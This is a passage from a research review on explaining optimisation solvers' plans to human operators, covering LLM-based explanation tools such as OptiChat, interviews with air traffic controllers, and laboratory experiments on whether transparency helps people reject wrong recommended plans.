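OptiChat's functions helped most with sensitivity questions, which need shadow prices, and diagnosing questions, which require calculating the smallest adjustments that would make the problem solvable. Language models that had to write their own code for these questions used rough methods that gave poor answers. The functions also prevent some misleading answers. Shadow prices are unreliable for models with yes-or-no decisions, so OptiChat tells the user that it can't do a sensitivity analysis and suggests asking about a specific change.

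OptiChat did worst on "why not" questions, which a controller seems most likely to ask about an unexpected plan. Judging from the percentages, there were 37 of these questions and o3 answered 29 correctly. The exact rate is uncertain with so few questions, but a controller could not safely assume that an answer was correct. o3 also took almost a minute on average to answer, compared with about 20 seconds for GPT-4.1.

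The types of error differed between the models. With GPT-4.1, 47% of the errors were in syntax, such as code that wouldn't run or a reference to something that doesn't exist in the optimisation model. With o3, only 10% were in syntax and 65% were in logic, where the request was valid but didn't match what the user meant. Combined with the overall error rates, this suggests that logic errors affected roughly 7% of the questions with o3 and 3% with GPT-4.1. So o3 may have made more of the errors that a user is unlikely to notice, even though it was more accurate overall.

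An automatic test can also miss logic errors. For "why not" questions, Chen and colleagues had a language model compare OptiChat's new objective value with the correct one. They then reviewed the matches by hand, because a wrong constraint can still produce the correct value. In the landing example, the mistaken constraint "A before C" would have passed the automatic check because it gives the correct cost of 14.

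Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Information Meets Large Language Models*, criticise OptiGuide for handling only simple changes, and not ones like a warehouse closure, which requires deleting a storage constraint and adjusting the distribution network. They also consider its explanations superficial, because these summarise the new result without giving the reasons for it. Their system, EOR, can add, change and delete constraints. It also measures how much a question alters the problem, by representing the problem before and after the change as networks of decisions and constraints and counting the edits needed to turn one into the other.

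This count measures the change to the problem, which can be very different from the change to the solution. Raising A's delay cost from 1 to 1.2 changes one number, and so does raising it to 2, so both changes get the same score. But BCA remains the best order after the first change, while ABC becomes the best after the second.

### What gets lost in the wording

A language model can leave out part of a correct result when putting it into words. Chen and colleagues saw no invented statements in OptiChat's replies when it had called the right function with the right details. For the four question types with ready-made functions, they scored the function call, not the reply.

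Lera-Leri and colleagues measured how many of the conflicting constraints a language model mentioned in its explanations. In their system, LLMxMIP, an expert prepares the translations from questions to constraints, and the language model writes only the final text. The solver finds an irreducible infeasible subset, which is a set of conflicting constraints, and the system gives it to the language model as a graph that links constraints involving the same decisions. The researchers compared this with giving GPT-4o the same constraints as a plain list, on 130 questions about degree plans and project schedules. With the graph, the explanations mentioned on average 84% of the constraints for degree plans and 85% for project schedules, compared with 64% and 69% with the list. The graph made little difference when there were fewer than five constraints, because GPT-4o mentioned nearly all of them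 even from the list.

Even 84% may not be enough, because an explanation that omits one of the conflicting constraints doesn't show that the alternative is impossible. If a controller wants A, B and C all to land by minute 4 and the reply mentions only the deadlines for B and C, the controller can see that landing B at minute 1 and C at minute 4 would work. The controller may then conclude that the system is wrong, or accept an insufficient reason.

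The explanations were also hard to read. According to a standard formula based on word and sentence length, a reader would need about 21 years of formal education to understand the ones about degree plans, whether GPT-4o was given the graph or the list. Such formulas are crude, but these explanations are meant for students choosing their courses.

Finding the conflicting constraints was usually faster than solving the original problem. For project schedules, it took a median of 3.3 seconds, compared with 31.2 seconds to solve the problem. More than three quarters of the explanations took less than a minute.

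### Trials with users

A system could get full marks in all these tests and still mislead a controller, because the tests treat the solver's model as correct. They also use questions with known answers, so they don't show which questions people would ask or how people would use the replies.

Li and colleagues deployed OptiGuide in the supply chain of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business. A solver there decides every hour which suppliers' servers to send to which data centres and when, and human planners confirm or override its decisions. Before OptiGuide, answering a single what-if question took more than three operators and an engineer. Early feedback from planners and engineers was positive. The system answered more than 90% of test questions correctly when the prompt contained similar examples. Li and colleagues do not report whether the planners' decisions to confirm or override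 improved.

Aydın and colleagues describe early attempts to make optimisation explainable through conversation as promising but fragmented. They count OptiChat among these attempts, along with a 2026 conference paper by Biemans, Troubil and others, *Explainable optimization: leveraging large language models for user-friendly explanations*.

*Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) tests whole conversations without recruiting people, by having language models play decision-makers in a San Francisco school scheduling problem. Each simulated person has a hidden formula for what they want, and the system has to discover it through conversation and also solve the problem. Single questions don't test this skill, which matters because a controller may realise only after seeing ABC that C's four-minute wait is unacceptable. However, the simulated people have fixed preferences, while a real controller may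 be unsure what they want or be persuaded by a fluent answer.

Fouilhé and colleagues tested a conversational interface on 131 members of the public, who had to plan a family's afternoon. There were 19 possible goals, such as shopping and taking the children to a match, and 224 minimal conflicts between them. Each goal was worth points, but the system had no access to the point values. Participants had 15 minutes to find the highest-scoring plan they could. One group chose questions from a fixed list and received answers from templates. The other group could type any question or pick one that the system suggested, and GPT-4.1-mini translated between the participants and the program that calculated the conflicts.

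The conversational group scored an average of 20.8 points out of 27 and the template group 20.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. About 15% of the conversational group and 14% of the template group found a best plan. The conversational group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful, however. They also asked fewer questions, 11 on average compared with 23, partly because one question, such as whether any other goal would fit, could cover many goals at once. The system had suggested about 62% of their questions.

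In the conversational group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), while the template group showed no such relationship. Fouilhé and colleagues see this as a sign that conversation helps people who make full use of it, but the people who asked more may simply have been trying harder.

Fouilhé and colleagues checked the translations of 100 of the typed or suggested questions and found that the system had interpreted 91 correctly. In most of the other cases, it either asked for an unnecessary clarification or passed the question to the language model that words the explanations without first calculating the conflicts. They did not measure whether the final explanations were correct. The conflicts were accurate and the task contained no planted errors, so the higher ratings cannot show whether conversation would help someone reject a bad plan.

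## Interviews and question studies on what controllers want explained

The methods described so far answer questions that researchers expect controllers to ask. In interviews and question studies, researchers test that expectation by asking people what they want explained, and when. The answers can show which questions come up in the work and how much time there is for a reply, but not whether an explanation would lead to better decisions.

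### Eight air traffic controllers and a hypothetical advisory

Most researchers studying explanation in air traffic control have built a display first and asked controllers about it afterwards. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) began by asking whether controllers need explanations at all. They interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers (ATCOs) from four nations for two to three and a half hours each. The controllers averaged 7.8 years of experience, and three were also instructors.

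Each controller imagined managing a busy sector, or block of airspace, at peak traffic. An AI system has detected a conflict and recommends turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another. The researchers went through 11 goals that a controller might have in this situation, and asked whether the controller would accept the advisory and whether they would need an explanation. For nine of the goals, the answers about explanations were:

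| Goal | Controllers who wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Write a report | All eight |
| Justify the decision to a supervisor | Seven |
| Understand why two similar conflicts led to different advice | Six |
| Learn new ways to resolve conflicts | Six |
| Resolve a disagreement with the advisory | Four |
| Adjust the advisory slightly to improve it | Four |
| Weigh the effect on another sector | Four |
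| Decide whether to trust an unfamiliar system | One, and two more on demand |
| Act on an advisory that matches their own view | None, except one on demand |

The other two goals were checking that the advisory was safe and checking it for bias, such as always dealing with higher aircraft first. Fennedy and colleagues describe a strong need for explanations for these goals too.

The two goals at the top of the table have little to do with deciding whether to accept the advisory, as most of the controllers said. Two of them hoped the AI would word a report to protect them. An explanation written for that purpose would defend a decision already made, so including evidence against the decision would serve little purpose.

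When the controllers ranked the goals by importance, talking to a supervisor and writing a report came last, with median ranks of 9.5 and 9.25. One controller said that such goals were "more suited for managers". Safety came first, with a median of 1.5. So the controllers most often wanted explanations for the goals they considered least important in live work. A report has to give reasons even if writing it does nothing to keep aircraft apart, so the near-unanimous demand for explanations in reports is weak evidence of demand while traffic is moving. The ranking is also uncertain because the differences between the goals were not statistically significant (p = .098), although with only eight people the test could easily have missed a real difference.

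All eight controllers would accept an advisory that matched their own view, and seven of them wanted no explanation for it. Skipping the explanation saves time if the controller and the system are both right, but leaves nothing to prompt the controller to check if both are wrong. For example, a controller who had forgotten about A's fuel limit would not ask for the explanation that might remind them.

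The controllers were split about explanations for advisories they disagreed with. One said they mostly wouldn't need an explanation after rejecting an advisory, while another said an explanation could completely change their decision. Without explanations, the first controller would probably keep rejecting some correct advisories.

Five of the eight participants saw no use for an explanation when they distrusted the system. One said that someone who distrusts the system will also be sceptical of its explanations. This is a good objection to explanations that the controller has to take on trust, but a weaker one to explanations the controller can check, such as a comparison of two landing orders with known delay costs.

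For live work, the controllers suggested short messages, highlighting traffic on the radar screen, a "Why?" button and an option to turn explanations off. One wanted any explanation to arrive at least two to three minutes before a conflict alert. The controllers preferred more detail after the shift, when they could read it alongside a replay of the radar picture.

### Wanting an explanation and deciding better with one

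None of the eight controllers saw a real advisory or explanation in the study, so their answers are predictions about their own behaviour. Fennedy and colleagues call the study preliminary and ask for objective measures in future work. Aydın and colleagues suggest recording whether people detect errors, how long they take to decide and how they revise their decisions. They would rather test explanations in real or realistic settings than with hypothetical scenarios. They also argue that what people say they want only partly reveals what they need.

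In the experiment by Fouilhé and colleagues, higher ratings for explanations did not come with significantly better plans. Conversely, a controller who wants no explanation for an advisory they agree with might still catch more errors if given one.

Interviews are better than experiments at uncovering reasons. An experiment may show that controllers ignored an explanation without showing whether it came too late, covered the wrong facts or told them what they already knew. A controller can say which it was, although people's accounts of their own decisions can be wrong.

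### The questions people ask about plans

Krarup and colleagues explain plans by adding the user's alternative to the problem, a method they based on a study of the questions people ask. They recruited 15 people with no background in planning and showed them three animated plans: a family crossing a river by boat, trucks and aeroplanes delivering six packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The researchers explained each problem beforehand, and participants watched each video until they had no more questions. Participants asked 168 questions, about 11 each, of which 157 were "why" questions, 6 were "what" and 5 were "how".

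The researchers sorted the questions into eight types, the first seven of which correspond to the restrictions that their system can add:

| Question | Number asked |
|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan? | 75 |
| Why this action at this point, and not that one? | 35 |
| Why is this action not in the plan? | 17 |
| Why does this action come before (or after) that one? | 10 |
| Why does this action happen outside a certain time window? | 6 |
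| Why does this action not happen earlier (or later)? | 6 |
| Why does this action not happen within a certain time window? | 2 |
| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 |

Krarup and colleagues count the first seven types, 89.9% of the questions, as contrastive. That figure depends on how they treated questions that asked why an action was in the plan without naming an alternative. They took the alternative to be leaving the action out. Only 35 questions named another action that the person had expected. The 75 questions in the top row give a planner little indication of what the person would have done instead.

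The instructions for the second and third videos limited participants to questions about decisions or actions in the plan, which discouraged questions about how the planner worked. This can't be the main reason for the result, because the first video had no such limit and 65 of its 67 questions were still "why" questions.

What people ask probably depends more on what they already know. Krarup and colleagues cite a study of people assessing an agent that played StarCraft, in which more than 70% of the questions were "what" questions. In another study, people learning to use an unfamiliar simulation tool mostly asked for definitions. When engineers introduced a planner to automate drilling, users first wanted to know whether the model was correct, and asked about individual actions once they trusted it. A controller who is new to a solver may similarly need to ask what a delay cost means before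 asking "why not A first?"

The proportions probably wouldn't hold for scheduling either. Every aircraft has to land, so nobody would ask why a landing is in the plan. Questions about order and timing, which made up only 24 of the 168 here, would be much more common.

In a later study with 20 volunteers, Krarup and colleagues tested their system on the plan for the two warehouse robots. Half the volunteers saw the original plan and the alternative with the differences and costs highlighted, and the other half saw them without highlighting. The median answer on a scale of satisfaction with the explanations was "somewhat agree" with highlighting and neutral without it. The study did not test whether anyone chose a better plan. In their comments, people who had seen the highlighting still wanted the reasons behind the differences, and one expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over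 anything else".

In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) asked 20 members of the public to explain why adding a restriction to a problem made the plan worse or impossible. Each participant saw four problems and explained two restrictions for each. Of the 160 explanations, 123 gave a cause, such as a weight limit on a bridge, and 37 only described a difference, such as a longer drive.

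The researchers then checked the reasons by removing the rule, duration or other feature that a participant had blamed and seeing whether the original and restricted problems now had equally good plans. Across the 265 times participants blamed such a feature, removing it eliminated the difference in plan quality in 159 cases, reduced it in 58 and had no effect in 48. For one question about a satellite with two imaging instruments, 27 of the 42 reasons were irrelevant. Many participants blamed the time needed to turn on and calibrate the extra instrument, but the satellite could do this while doing something else.

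Krarup, Coles and colleagues recommend that automatic explanations follow the pattern of human ones, giving causes that account for the whole difference. A system should also test each cause, as the satellite example shows. "The second instrument takes time to calibrate" sounds right, and a user could easily accept it without noticing that it explains nothing.

### When an explanation should appear

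The European research project TAPAS tested explanations with operational staff in Spain in two three-day trials, one on flow management and one on conflict resolution (Valle, Lema and colleagues, 2022, *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*). In the flow management trial, researchers watched the staff at work and collected their views through questionnaires and debriefings.

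The flow management system planned one day ahead. It identified sectors where demand would exceed 110% of capacity and proposed ground delays or altitude limits to deal with all the overloads together. A second screen showed how the solution had developed step by step. It also showed a decision tree that imitated the system's choices for each flight, with arguments for and against an additional delay.

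The staff found the explanations appropriate but said they wouldn't consult the step-by-step detail during operations, though they thought it would probably be useful for training and certification. For daily work, they wanted to see the effect on each sector, the delay saved and the number of flights affected. They had to accept or reject a solution as a whole, even if it changed traffic in several sectors, so its overall effect mattered to them. In the first section's terms, they wanted an explanation of the solution and had little use for one of the algorithm.

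The conflict resolution system looked ten minutes ahead and ranked instructions that the controller could give to the aircraft. It displayed the conflict, how close the aircraft would come and the proposed instructions, but had no separate explanation component. The controllers said the display was enough, and that more information would not necessarily have improved their understanding in the short time available. They wanted to see a single solution by default, with the option to look for others. They tended to accept a proposed instruction that solved the conflict, even when they would have chosen a different one.

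Valle and colleagues also made the conflict resolution system malfunction while it was issuing instructions automatically. The controllers noticed every time and took over, which the researchers had expected because the participants were well trained. The study thus recorded what the controllers did as well as what they said, but it did not compare them with controllers who had a different display.

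They conclude that users need to trust the system more than they need explanations, and that seeing the effect of a solution seems more valuable than an explanation of it. The project's publicity gives a different impression. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European body that funded the project, says in a news item that the flow management trial helped to confirm explainability as a key element in developing trust. CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, quotes the project's coordinator on "impressive user acceptance". The accounts are easier to reconcile if "explainability" includes showing what a solution would do. The paper is the better guide to design, because it reports which information the staff wanted and which they would have ignored.

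Both TAPAS and the interviews by Fennedy and colleagues suggest that explanations are most welcome in training. All eight controllers in the Fennedy interviews said explanations had been very important when they were trainees. An instructor can pause a simulator to explain a decision, which nobody can do with live traffic.

Controllers also learn about their tools by using them. The flow management staff in TAPAS described CASA, Europe's slot allocation system, as a black box they trust because it resolves the overloads. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed work in two UK operations rooms and talked with 12 controllers, for about an hour on average. One controller said at least half of the potential conflicts a tool flagged were never conflicts, and that the skill lay in "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another said a tool was right 90% of the time, but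 had learned to be careful in situations where it had been wrong before. Controllers share such experience with colleagues on their shift.

Procter and Rouncefield conclude that a tool can be useful without being perfectly reliable, provided controllers know when to rely on it. They want explanations to help controllers connect the tool's behaviour with the circumstances in which it occurs. For a solver, such an explanation might be "these schedules are less reliable in strong winds, because the landing times assume normal speeds". A controller could use this to judge many schedules, whereas the answer to "why doesn't aircraft A land first?" applies to only one.

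Learning from experience is harder with strategic decisions. A controller who ignores a conflict warning finds out within minutes whether the conflict was real. A flow manager can see that a set of departure slots prevented an overload, but not whether another set would have prevented it with less delay.

### Dispatchers, schedulers and model developers

A few studies outside air traffic control have interviewed people who use or build similar systems. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) studied specialist dispatchers who send critical care teams to emergencies. The dispatchers were reluctant to let an algorithm suggest which team to send. If it did, they would want information on the intermediate steps they would have gone through themselves. Some of what they know comes from audio or video from the scene, so seeing these steps might help them notice where the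 algorithm lacked something they had just heard or seen.

*Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (2022) interviewed ten managers and assistants at J.P. Morgan who had used a tool to produce staff schedules. The participants explained why a schedule had not met certain employees' preferences. Their explanations of the same schedule ranged from detailed to very general, although nearly everyone gave their familiarity with the tool the highest rating. Some of Fennedy's controllers similarly recalled that each instructor explained the same situation differently. Designers who want to copy how experts explain solutions may therefore find that the experts have no common method.

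*It Was a Magical Box* (Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people in the United States who build optimisation models, six of them PhD students. These developers have different needs from operators, but they see how operators and other clients react to a solver's first solutions. One developer in transport said that "99% of the time, something was not included in the model", and that the client would object that a solution couldn't be carried out, for a reason nobody had mentioned before.

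Seven of the 15 developers described showing solutions to experts in this way. One who worked in education considered it the best way to get people to examine a plan critically. The developers used small examples and pictures that suited the client, such as sample timetables for school administrators. They also checked solutions themselves with informal "sniff tests", and one had spotted impossible pick-up and drop-off times by eye. By their account, people often find missing constraints by looking at the solution, without an explanation of why the solver chose it. However, they do this during development, when there is time to discuss a solution and no aircraft is waiting for a decision.

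Such accounts can include only errors that somebody noticed. One consultant worried that people with no training in optimisation who build models with automated tools could get a wrong answer "and not know it".

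## Laboratory experiments on accepting and rejecting recommended plans

In laboratory experiments, researchers deliberately put errors into the plans, so they can count the errors that people miss as well as those they catch. In most of these experiments, students accept or reject one recommended plan at a time, and the researchers vary how much of the reasoning behind it appears on the screen.

### Choosing between two uncrewed vehicles

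A group at the University of Western Australia has run many of these experiments with a single task, managing uncrewed vehicles. On each mission, the participant sees a map with a search area and two vehicles, which can be aircraft, boats or ground vehicles. Each vehicle has scores for travel time to the area, ease of detection and fuel use, and lower scores are better. Each mission has a weight for each score, such as 80%, 10% and 10%. Symbols on the map represent conditions such as rain, and a symbol on a vehicle's route changes one of that vehicle's scores by the number beside the symbol.

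An automated aid, the Recommender, does the same calculation. It presents the vehicle it calculates to be better as Plan A and the other as Plan B, and the participant chooses one. The aid is sometimes wrong because the researchers make it miss a condition or use the wrong number.

Suppose time has a weight of 80% and the vehicles score equally on everything else. Vehicle 1 needs 30 minutes and vehicle 2 needs 36, but a thunderstorm on vehicle 1's route adds 14 minutes. Vehicle 2 is therefore better, at 36 minutes compared with 44. If the aid leaves out the storm, it wrongly recommends vehicle 1. If it includes the storm but adds only 10 minutes, it still correctly recommends vehicle 2 despite the error.

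The researchers vary the transparency of the aid, or how much of its reasoning appears on the screen. They base their displays on the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen and others proposed in a 2014 report for the US Army Research Laboratory. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. The model has three levels of information: the aid's goal, the reasons for its recommendation, and the outcome it predicts if the person follows the advice.

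A low-transparency display covers roughly the first level. It is a table with larger rows for the scores that the aid treats as more important. A high-transparency display covers all three levels. It labels one vehicle "better" and the other "poorer" on each score, and a bar chart shows how the aid calculated the scores. Each bar has symbols above it for the conditions that the aid took into account, along with the numbers it added or subtracted.

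Participants can find either planted error by comparing this chart with the map. If the aid left out the thunderstorm, vehicle 1's bar shows 30 minutes with no storm symbol above it, although the map shows a storm on the route. If the aid used the wrong number, the chart shows +10 where the map shows +14. Participants then have to work out whether the error changes which vehicle is better.

### Sensitivity and bias

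Researchers summarise the participants' choices with two measures from signal detection theory. Sensitivity, $d'$ ("d-prime"), measures how well a person tells right recommendations from wrong ones. Bias, $c$, measures how much the person leans towards accepting or rejecting recommendations in general. If $H$ is the share of right recommendations that the person accepts and $F$ is the share of wrong ones that they accept, then

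$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right].$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A person who accepts right and wrong recommendations equally often has a $d'$ of 0. A negative $c$ means the person leans towards accepting.

The first section described a controller who receives 80 right advisories and 20 wrong ones. The two measures separate the three cases clearly:

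| | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Correct decisions | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 60 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72 | 0.93 | −0.21 |
| Explanations that make everything sound convincing | 70 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 72 | −0.13 | −1.22 |
| More informative explanations | 66 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 84 | 2.22 | 0.17 |

With the convincing explanations, the controller can no longer tell right advisories from wrong ones. The number of correct decisions stays at 72 only because most of the advisories are right.

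A person's $d'$ can rise even if they don't catch more errors, because it also rises when they accept more correct recommendations and the same number of wrong ones as before.

Leaning towards acceptance isn't necessarily a mistake either. It makes sense if the aid is usually right and the two kinds of error are equally costly. In the standard theory, the best value of $c$ is

$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{wrong}}}{p_{\text{right}}} \times \frac{k_{\text{accept}}}{k_{\text{reject}}}\right),$$

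where $p_{\text{wrong}}$ and $p_{\text{right}}$ are the shares of wrong and right recommendations, $k_{\text{accept}}$ is the cost of accepting a wrong one and $k_{\text{reject}}$ is the cost of rejecting a right one. For an aid that is right 75% of the time, a person with a $d'$ of 2 should have a $c$ of about −0.55 if the costs are equal. If accepting a wrong plan is more than three times as costly as rejecting a right one, the person should lean towards rejecting. An air traffic controller may well be in that position.

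### More right plans accepted, no more wrong plans rejected

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave the vehicle task to 131 students with an average age of 20. Each completed 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high, in an order that varied between participants. They had up to 25 seconds per mission and found out afterwards whether they and the aid had been right. The aid recommended the better vehicle 75% of the time, and the researchers told participants that it was "only reasonably reliable". In 10% of the missions where the recommendation was right, the aid made a harmless error, so that participants could not rely on choosing Plan B whenever they spotted a mistake.

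| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 86% | 91% |
| Correct rejections | 72% | 73% |
| $d'$ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| $c$ | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time to make a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in correct rejections. Over 100 missions, participants accepted about four more of the 75 right plans with high transparency than with low, and about seven of the 25 wrong plans with either. High transparency made participants faster, more trusting and more accurate overall, but it did not help them reject wrong plans.

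The shift towards acceptance was reasonable for these participants. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the formula above gives a best $c$ of about −0.6 with low transparency and −0.5 with high transparency, so participants still leaned towards acceptance less than they should have. The shift is more worrying in jobs where accepting a bad plan is the worse error.

The aid itself helped little. In 20 practice missions without it, participants chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time. Judging by the hits and correct rejections, they were right about 82% of the time with the aid at low transparency and about 86% at high transparency. They were better at the task than the aid was, which is probably not true of a controller checking a solver's schedule for twenty aircraft.

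One likely reason participants missed errors that were on the screen is that checking takes effort. There were up to three conditions to compare in each mission, and finding an error didn't settle the choice because the error might be harmless. The display also outlined the supposedly better vehicle's bars in green, which gave participants a quicker way to decide. But after an error the outline could be around the wrong bars, so a participant who looked only at the outlines would have had more reason to accept a wrong plan. The experiment didn't record where people looked, so it can't show how many did this.

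About half of the participants also saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant a 90% chance of being right and "somewhat confident" meant 60%, and both figures were accurate. Participants relied on the aid more when it was highly confident, accepting 91% of the right plans compared with 87% when it was somewhat confident. But they also rejected fewer of the wrong plans, 64% compared with 74%. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and participants who saw the confidence ratings did no better overall than those who didn't. Seeing that the aid was less confident didn't prompt them to make better use of the high-transparency display either.

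### How well the result holds up

Earlier experiments with uncrewed vehicles had mixed results. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that Mercado and colleagues (2016) and Stowers and colleagues (2020) found that people used the aid more accurately when it was more transparent. Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that transparency made people more inclined to agree with the aid, reduced correct rejections and lowered sensitivity.

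*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments that the Western Australian group had run with the vehicle task. On average, high transparency increased hits, $d'$ and trust, and made people faster. It also increased the bias towards agreeing and had no significant effect on correct rejections. The pooled result is better evidence than any one of the experiments, but all six came from the same group and used nearly the same display, so they can't show whether a different display would help people reject wrong plans.

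The aid's reliability also matters. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people an aid that worked without error on either 65% or 90% of missions. Some participants saw only the aid's final scores, and others also saw how it had calculated them. Participants had to choose a vehicle and say whether the aid's information was accurate, and a response counted as a hit only if both answers were right.

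Among people who saw only the final scores, those with the less reliable aid had fewer hits than those with the more reliable one. This difference disappeared when the display also showed the calculations. People with the less reliable aid could evidently use the calculations to recognise when it was right.

Even when they saw the calculations, participants missed some of the more reliable aid's rare errors. They rejected only 65% of its wrong plans, compared with 76% of the less reliable aid's. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examine the display less closely when the aid is usually right. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, because the overall test for an interaction between transparency and reliability was not significant for correct rejections (p = .12), and participants with the more reliable aid saw only 12 missions with an error of any kind, including harmless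 ones. But if the effect is real, it is a problem for controllers, whose tools are presumably right more than 65% of the time.

Higher stakes seem to make people more careful. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues let participants check the aid's advice with a calculator, but deducted money each time they used it. When a wrong choice would cost more, participants used the calculator more often and were more likely to reject wrong advice.

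In the same experiment, higher transparency reduced checking without making decisions more accurate. Loft and colleagues consider this a benefit because people saved time. That is reasonable if the display gave participants the information they would otherwise have got from the calculator. But participants could also have checked less because the aid looked more competent. In a job where errors are rarer and more serious, the time saved would not then justify the reduced checking.

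### Information without a recommendation

If recommendations discourage people from examining the information, a designer could show the information alone. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this with 142 students. One group saw no additional information, another saw the scores the system calculated, and a third also saw the calculations. Every participant did one block of 60 missions with recommendations, 82.5% of which were right, and one block without.

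Participants chose the better vehicle 89% of the time with recommendations and 85% without, and were about a second faster with them. But participants who saw additional information were slightly worse at judging whether that information was accurate when it came with a recommendation (93% compared with 94%). Gegoff and colleagues take this as a sign that people examine the information more closely when they have to decide for themselves. The difference is statistically significant but only one percentage point, so in this task hiding the recommendation would have done more harm, through slower decisions and four percentage points fewer correct choices, than good.

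The additional information improved choices only when participants also had a recommendation. This finding needs some caution because it comes from separate comparisons with and without recommendations, and the direct test of whether the benefit differed between the two was not significant.

Participants who saw only the final scores took 19.9 seconds to make a correct decision, while those who also saw the calculations took 15.7 seconds. Extra information can therefore speed up decisions if it saves people from reconstructing the calculation themselves.

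### Letting people ask for an explanation

Some of the air traffic controllers in the interviews wanted a "Why?" button. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested something similar by letting students choose between low and high transparency for each mission. They expected people who had asked for the information to study it more thoroughly and reject more wrong plans.

In two experiments, with 73 and 88 participants, people chose high transparency on 39% and 43% of missions, although there was no penalty for doing so. In the second experiment, 21 people never chose it and 12 always did. In the first, participants rated the difficulty of each mission before choosing, and tended to ask for high transparency on the harder ones. Higher stakes did not significantly change how often they asked for it.

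Having the choice did not improve correct rejections or $d'$ in either experiment. One possible reason is that people asked for the explanation when a mission looked difficult. The aid can also miss a thunderstorm on an easy mission, when a participant who feels sure of the answer has no reason to ask for it. The controllers who told interviewers they wouldn't want an explanation for an advisory they agreed with would face the same problem.

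These experiments also did not reproduce a clear overall benefit of high transparency. In the second, $d'$ was higher with high transparency only among people who used it in the last of three blocks. Participants may need practice before such a display helps them, and they get little in a single session of two and a half hours.

### Ships and convoys

Two other tasks suggest that the effect of transparency depends on what the explanation contains. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, asked students to steer a ship to avoid a collision. An aid recommended a turn. The general rule was to turn right and pass behind the other ship, but a left turn was sometimes better because it kept the ships further apart.

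In an earlier experiment, participants often rejected correct advice to turn left, apparently because it broke the rule. In the new one, the aid took the rule into account along with safety and efficiency, and the researchers told all 72 participants so. Participants now followed 61% of the correct recommendations to turn left, up from 48%. They also followed 68% of the wrong recommendations, down from 85%.

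This is one of the few results in which people accepted more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, but it has two serious weaknesses. First, the comparison is with a different experiment rather than a control group, and both the instructions and the aid's calculation had changed. Second, the figure for wrong advice comes from only four wrong recommendations per person. Even so, the idea is plausible and easy to apply. If a controller is likely to reject a solution because it appears to ignore a rule, a designer can explain in training that the solver has already considered the rule.

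In their second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues showed confidence ratings to half of 56 participants. Those who saw the ratings followed 76% of the right recommendations and 61% of the wrong ones, compared with 75% and 51% for those who didn't. Neither difference was significant, but the larger one was an increase in following wrong recommendations. As in the vehicle task, confidence ratings showed no sign of helping people catch errors.

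Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, studied people who supervised a convoy of three vehicles while doing other tasks. A software agent sometimes suggested a different route. In the first experiment, participants had information only about their current route, and seeing the agent's reasons made them less likely to accept its suggestions uncritically. When the researchers added ambiguous information, participants became more complacent again and performed worse. In the second experiment, participants also had information about the suggested route, and the agent's reasons made little difference to complacency.

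The second experiment is closer to a controller's situation, because a controller usually has a lot of information about the traffic. The first is still relevant in practice, because it suggests that showing controllers a fact they can't interpret may do more harm than leaving it out. A long list of delay costs without units could have this effect.

### Explanations of whole plans

In the vehicle task, the recommendation is a choice between two options. Solvers usually produce complete plans, and a few experiments have tested explanations of these. Most measured whether people understood the plan or found a better one, not how often they accepted right plans and rejected wrong ones.

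The multi-robot experiment by Schneider and colleagues came closest to testing whether people could detect errors. In each of six scenarios, a planner assigned seven rescue tasks, such as clearing debris, to four robots. Two scenarios were correct, and the other four each contained five errors in the data, such as in a robot's speed or a task's requirements. Participants first said whether the plan looked right. If they thought not, they could propose a different assignment, read a comparison of the two plans and correct the data.

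Each group had only 11 participants, and both groups received explanations, but one group's explanations showed more of the data. If a participant asked why the dump truck was not doing a task assigned to the ambulance, the more detailed explanation could show that the planner was using a speed of 40 metres per second for the ambulance and 4 for the dump truck. The ambulance's real top speed was 8, so the error was easy to see. In other cases, participants with the less detailed explanation were told only that the proposed assignment was impossible, while those with the more detailed one were shown what each robot could do and what the task required.

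The group with the detailed explanations fixed about twice as many errors as the other group and made fewer unnecessary corrections, 1.3 on average compared with 5.2. But 75% of their scenarios still ended with at least one error, and participants rarely realised it. At the end, they were right about whether the plan was correct only 18% of the time, compared with 23% in the other group. Before seeing any explanation, the two groups had judged the original plans correctly 77% and 70% of the time.

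The explanations may have led people to think they had finished when they had not. An explanation of one comparison shows only the data behind that comparison, so a participant could correct the ambulance's speed and never see a false figure for a fire engine. Similarly, a controller learns little about the rest of a schedule from the answer to one question.

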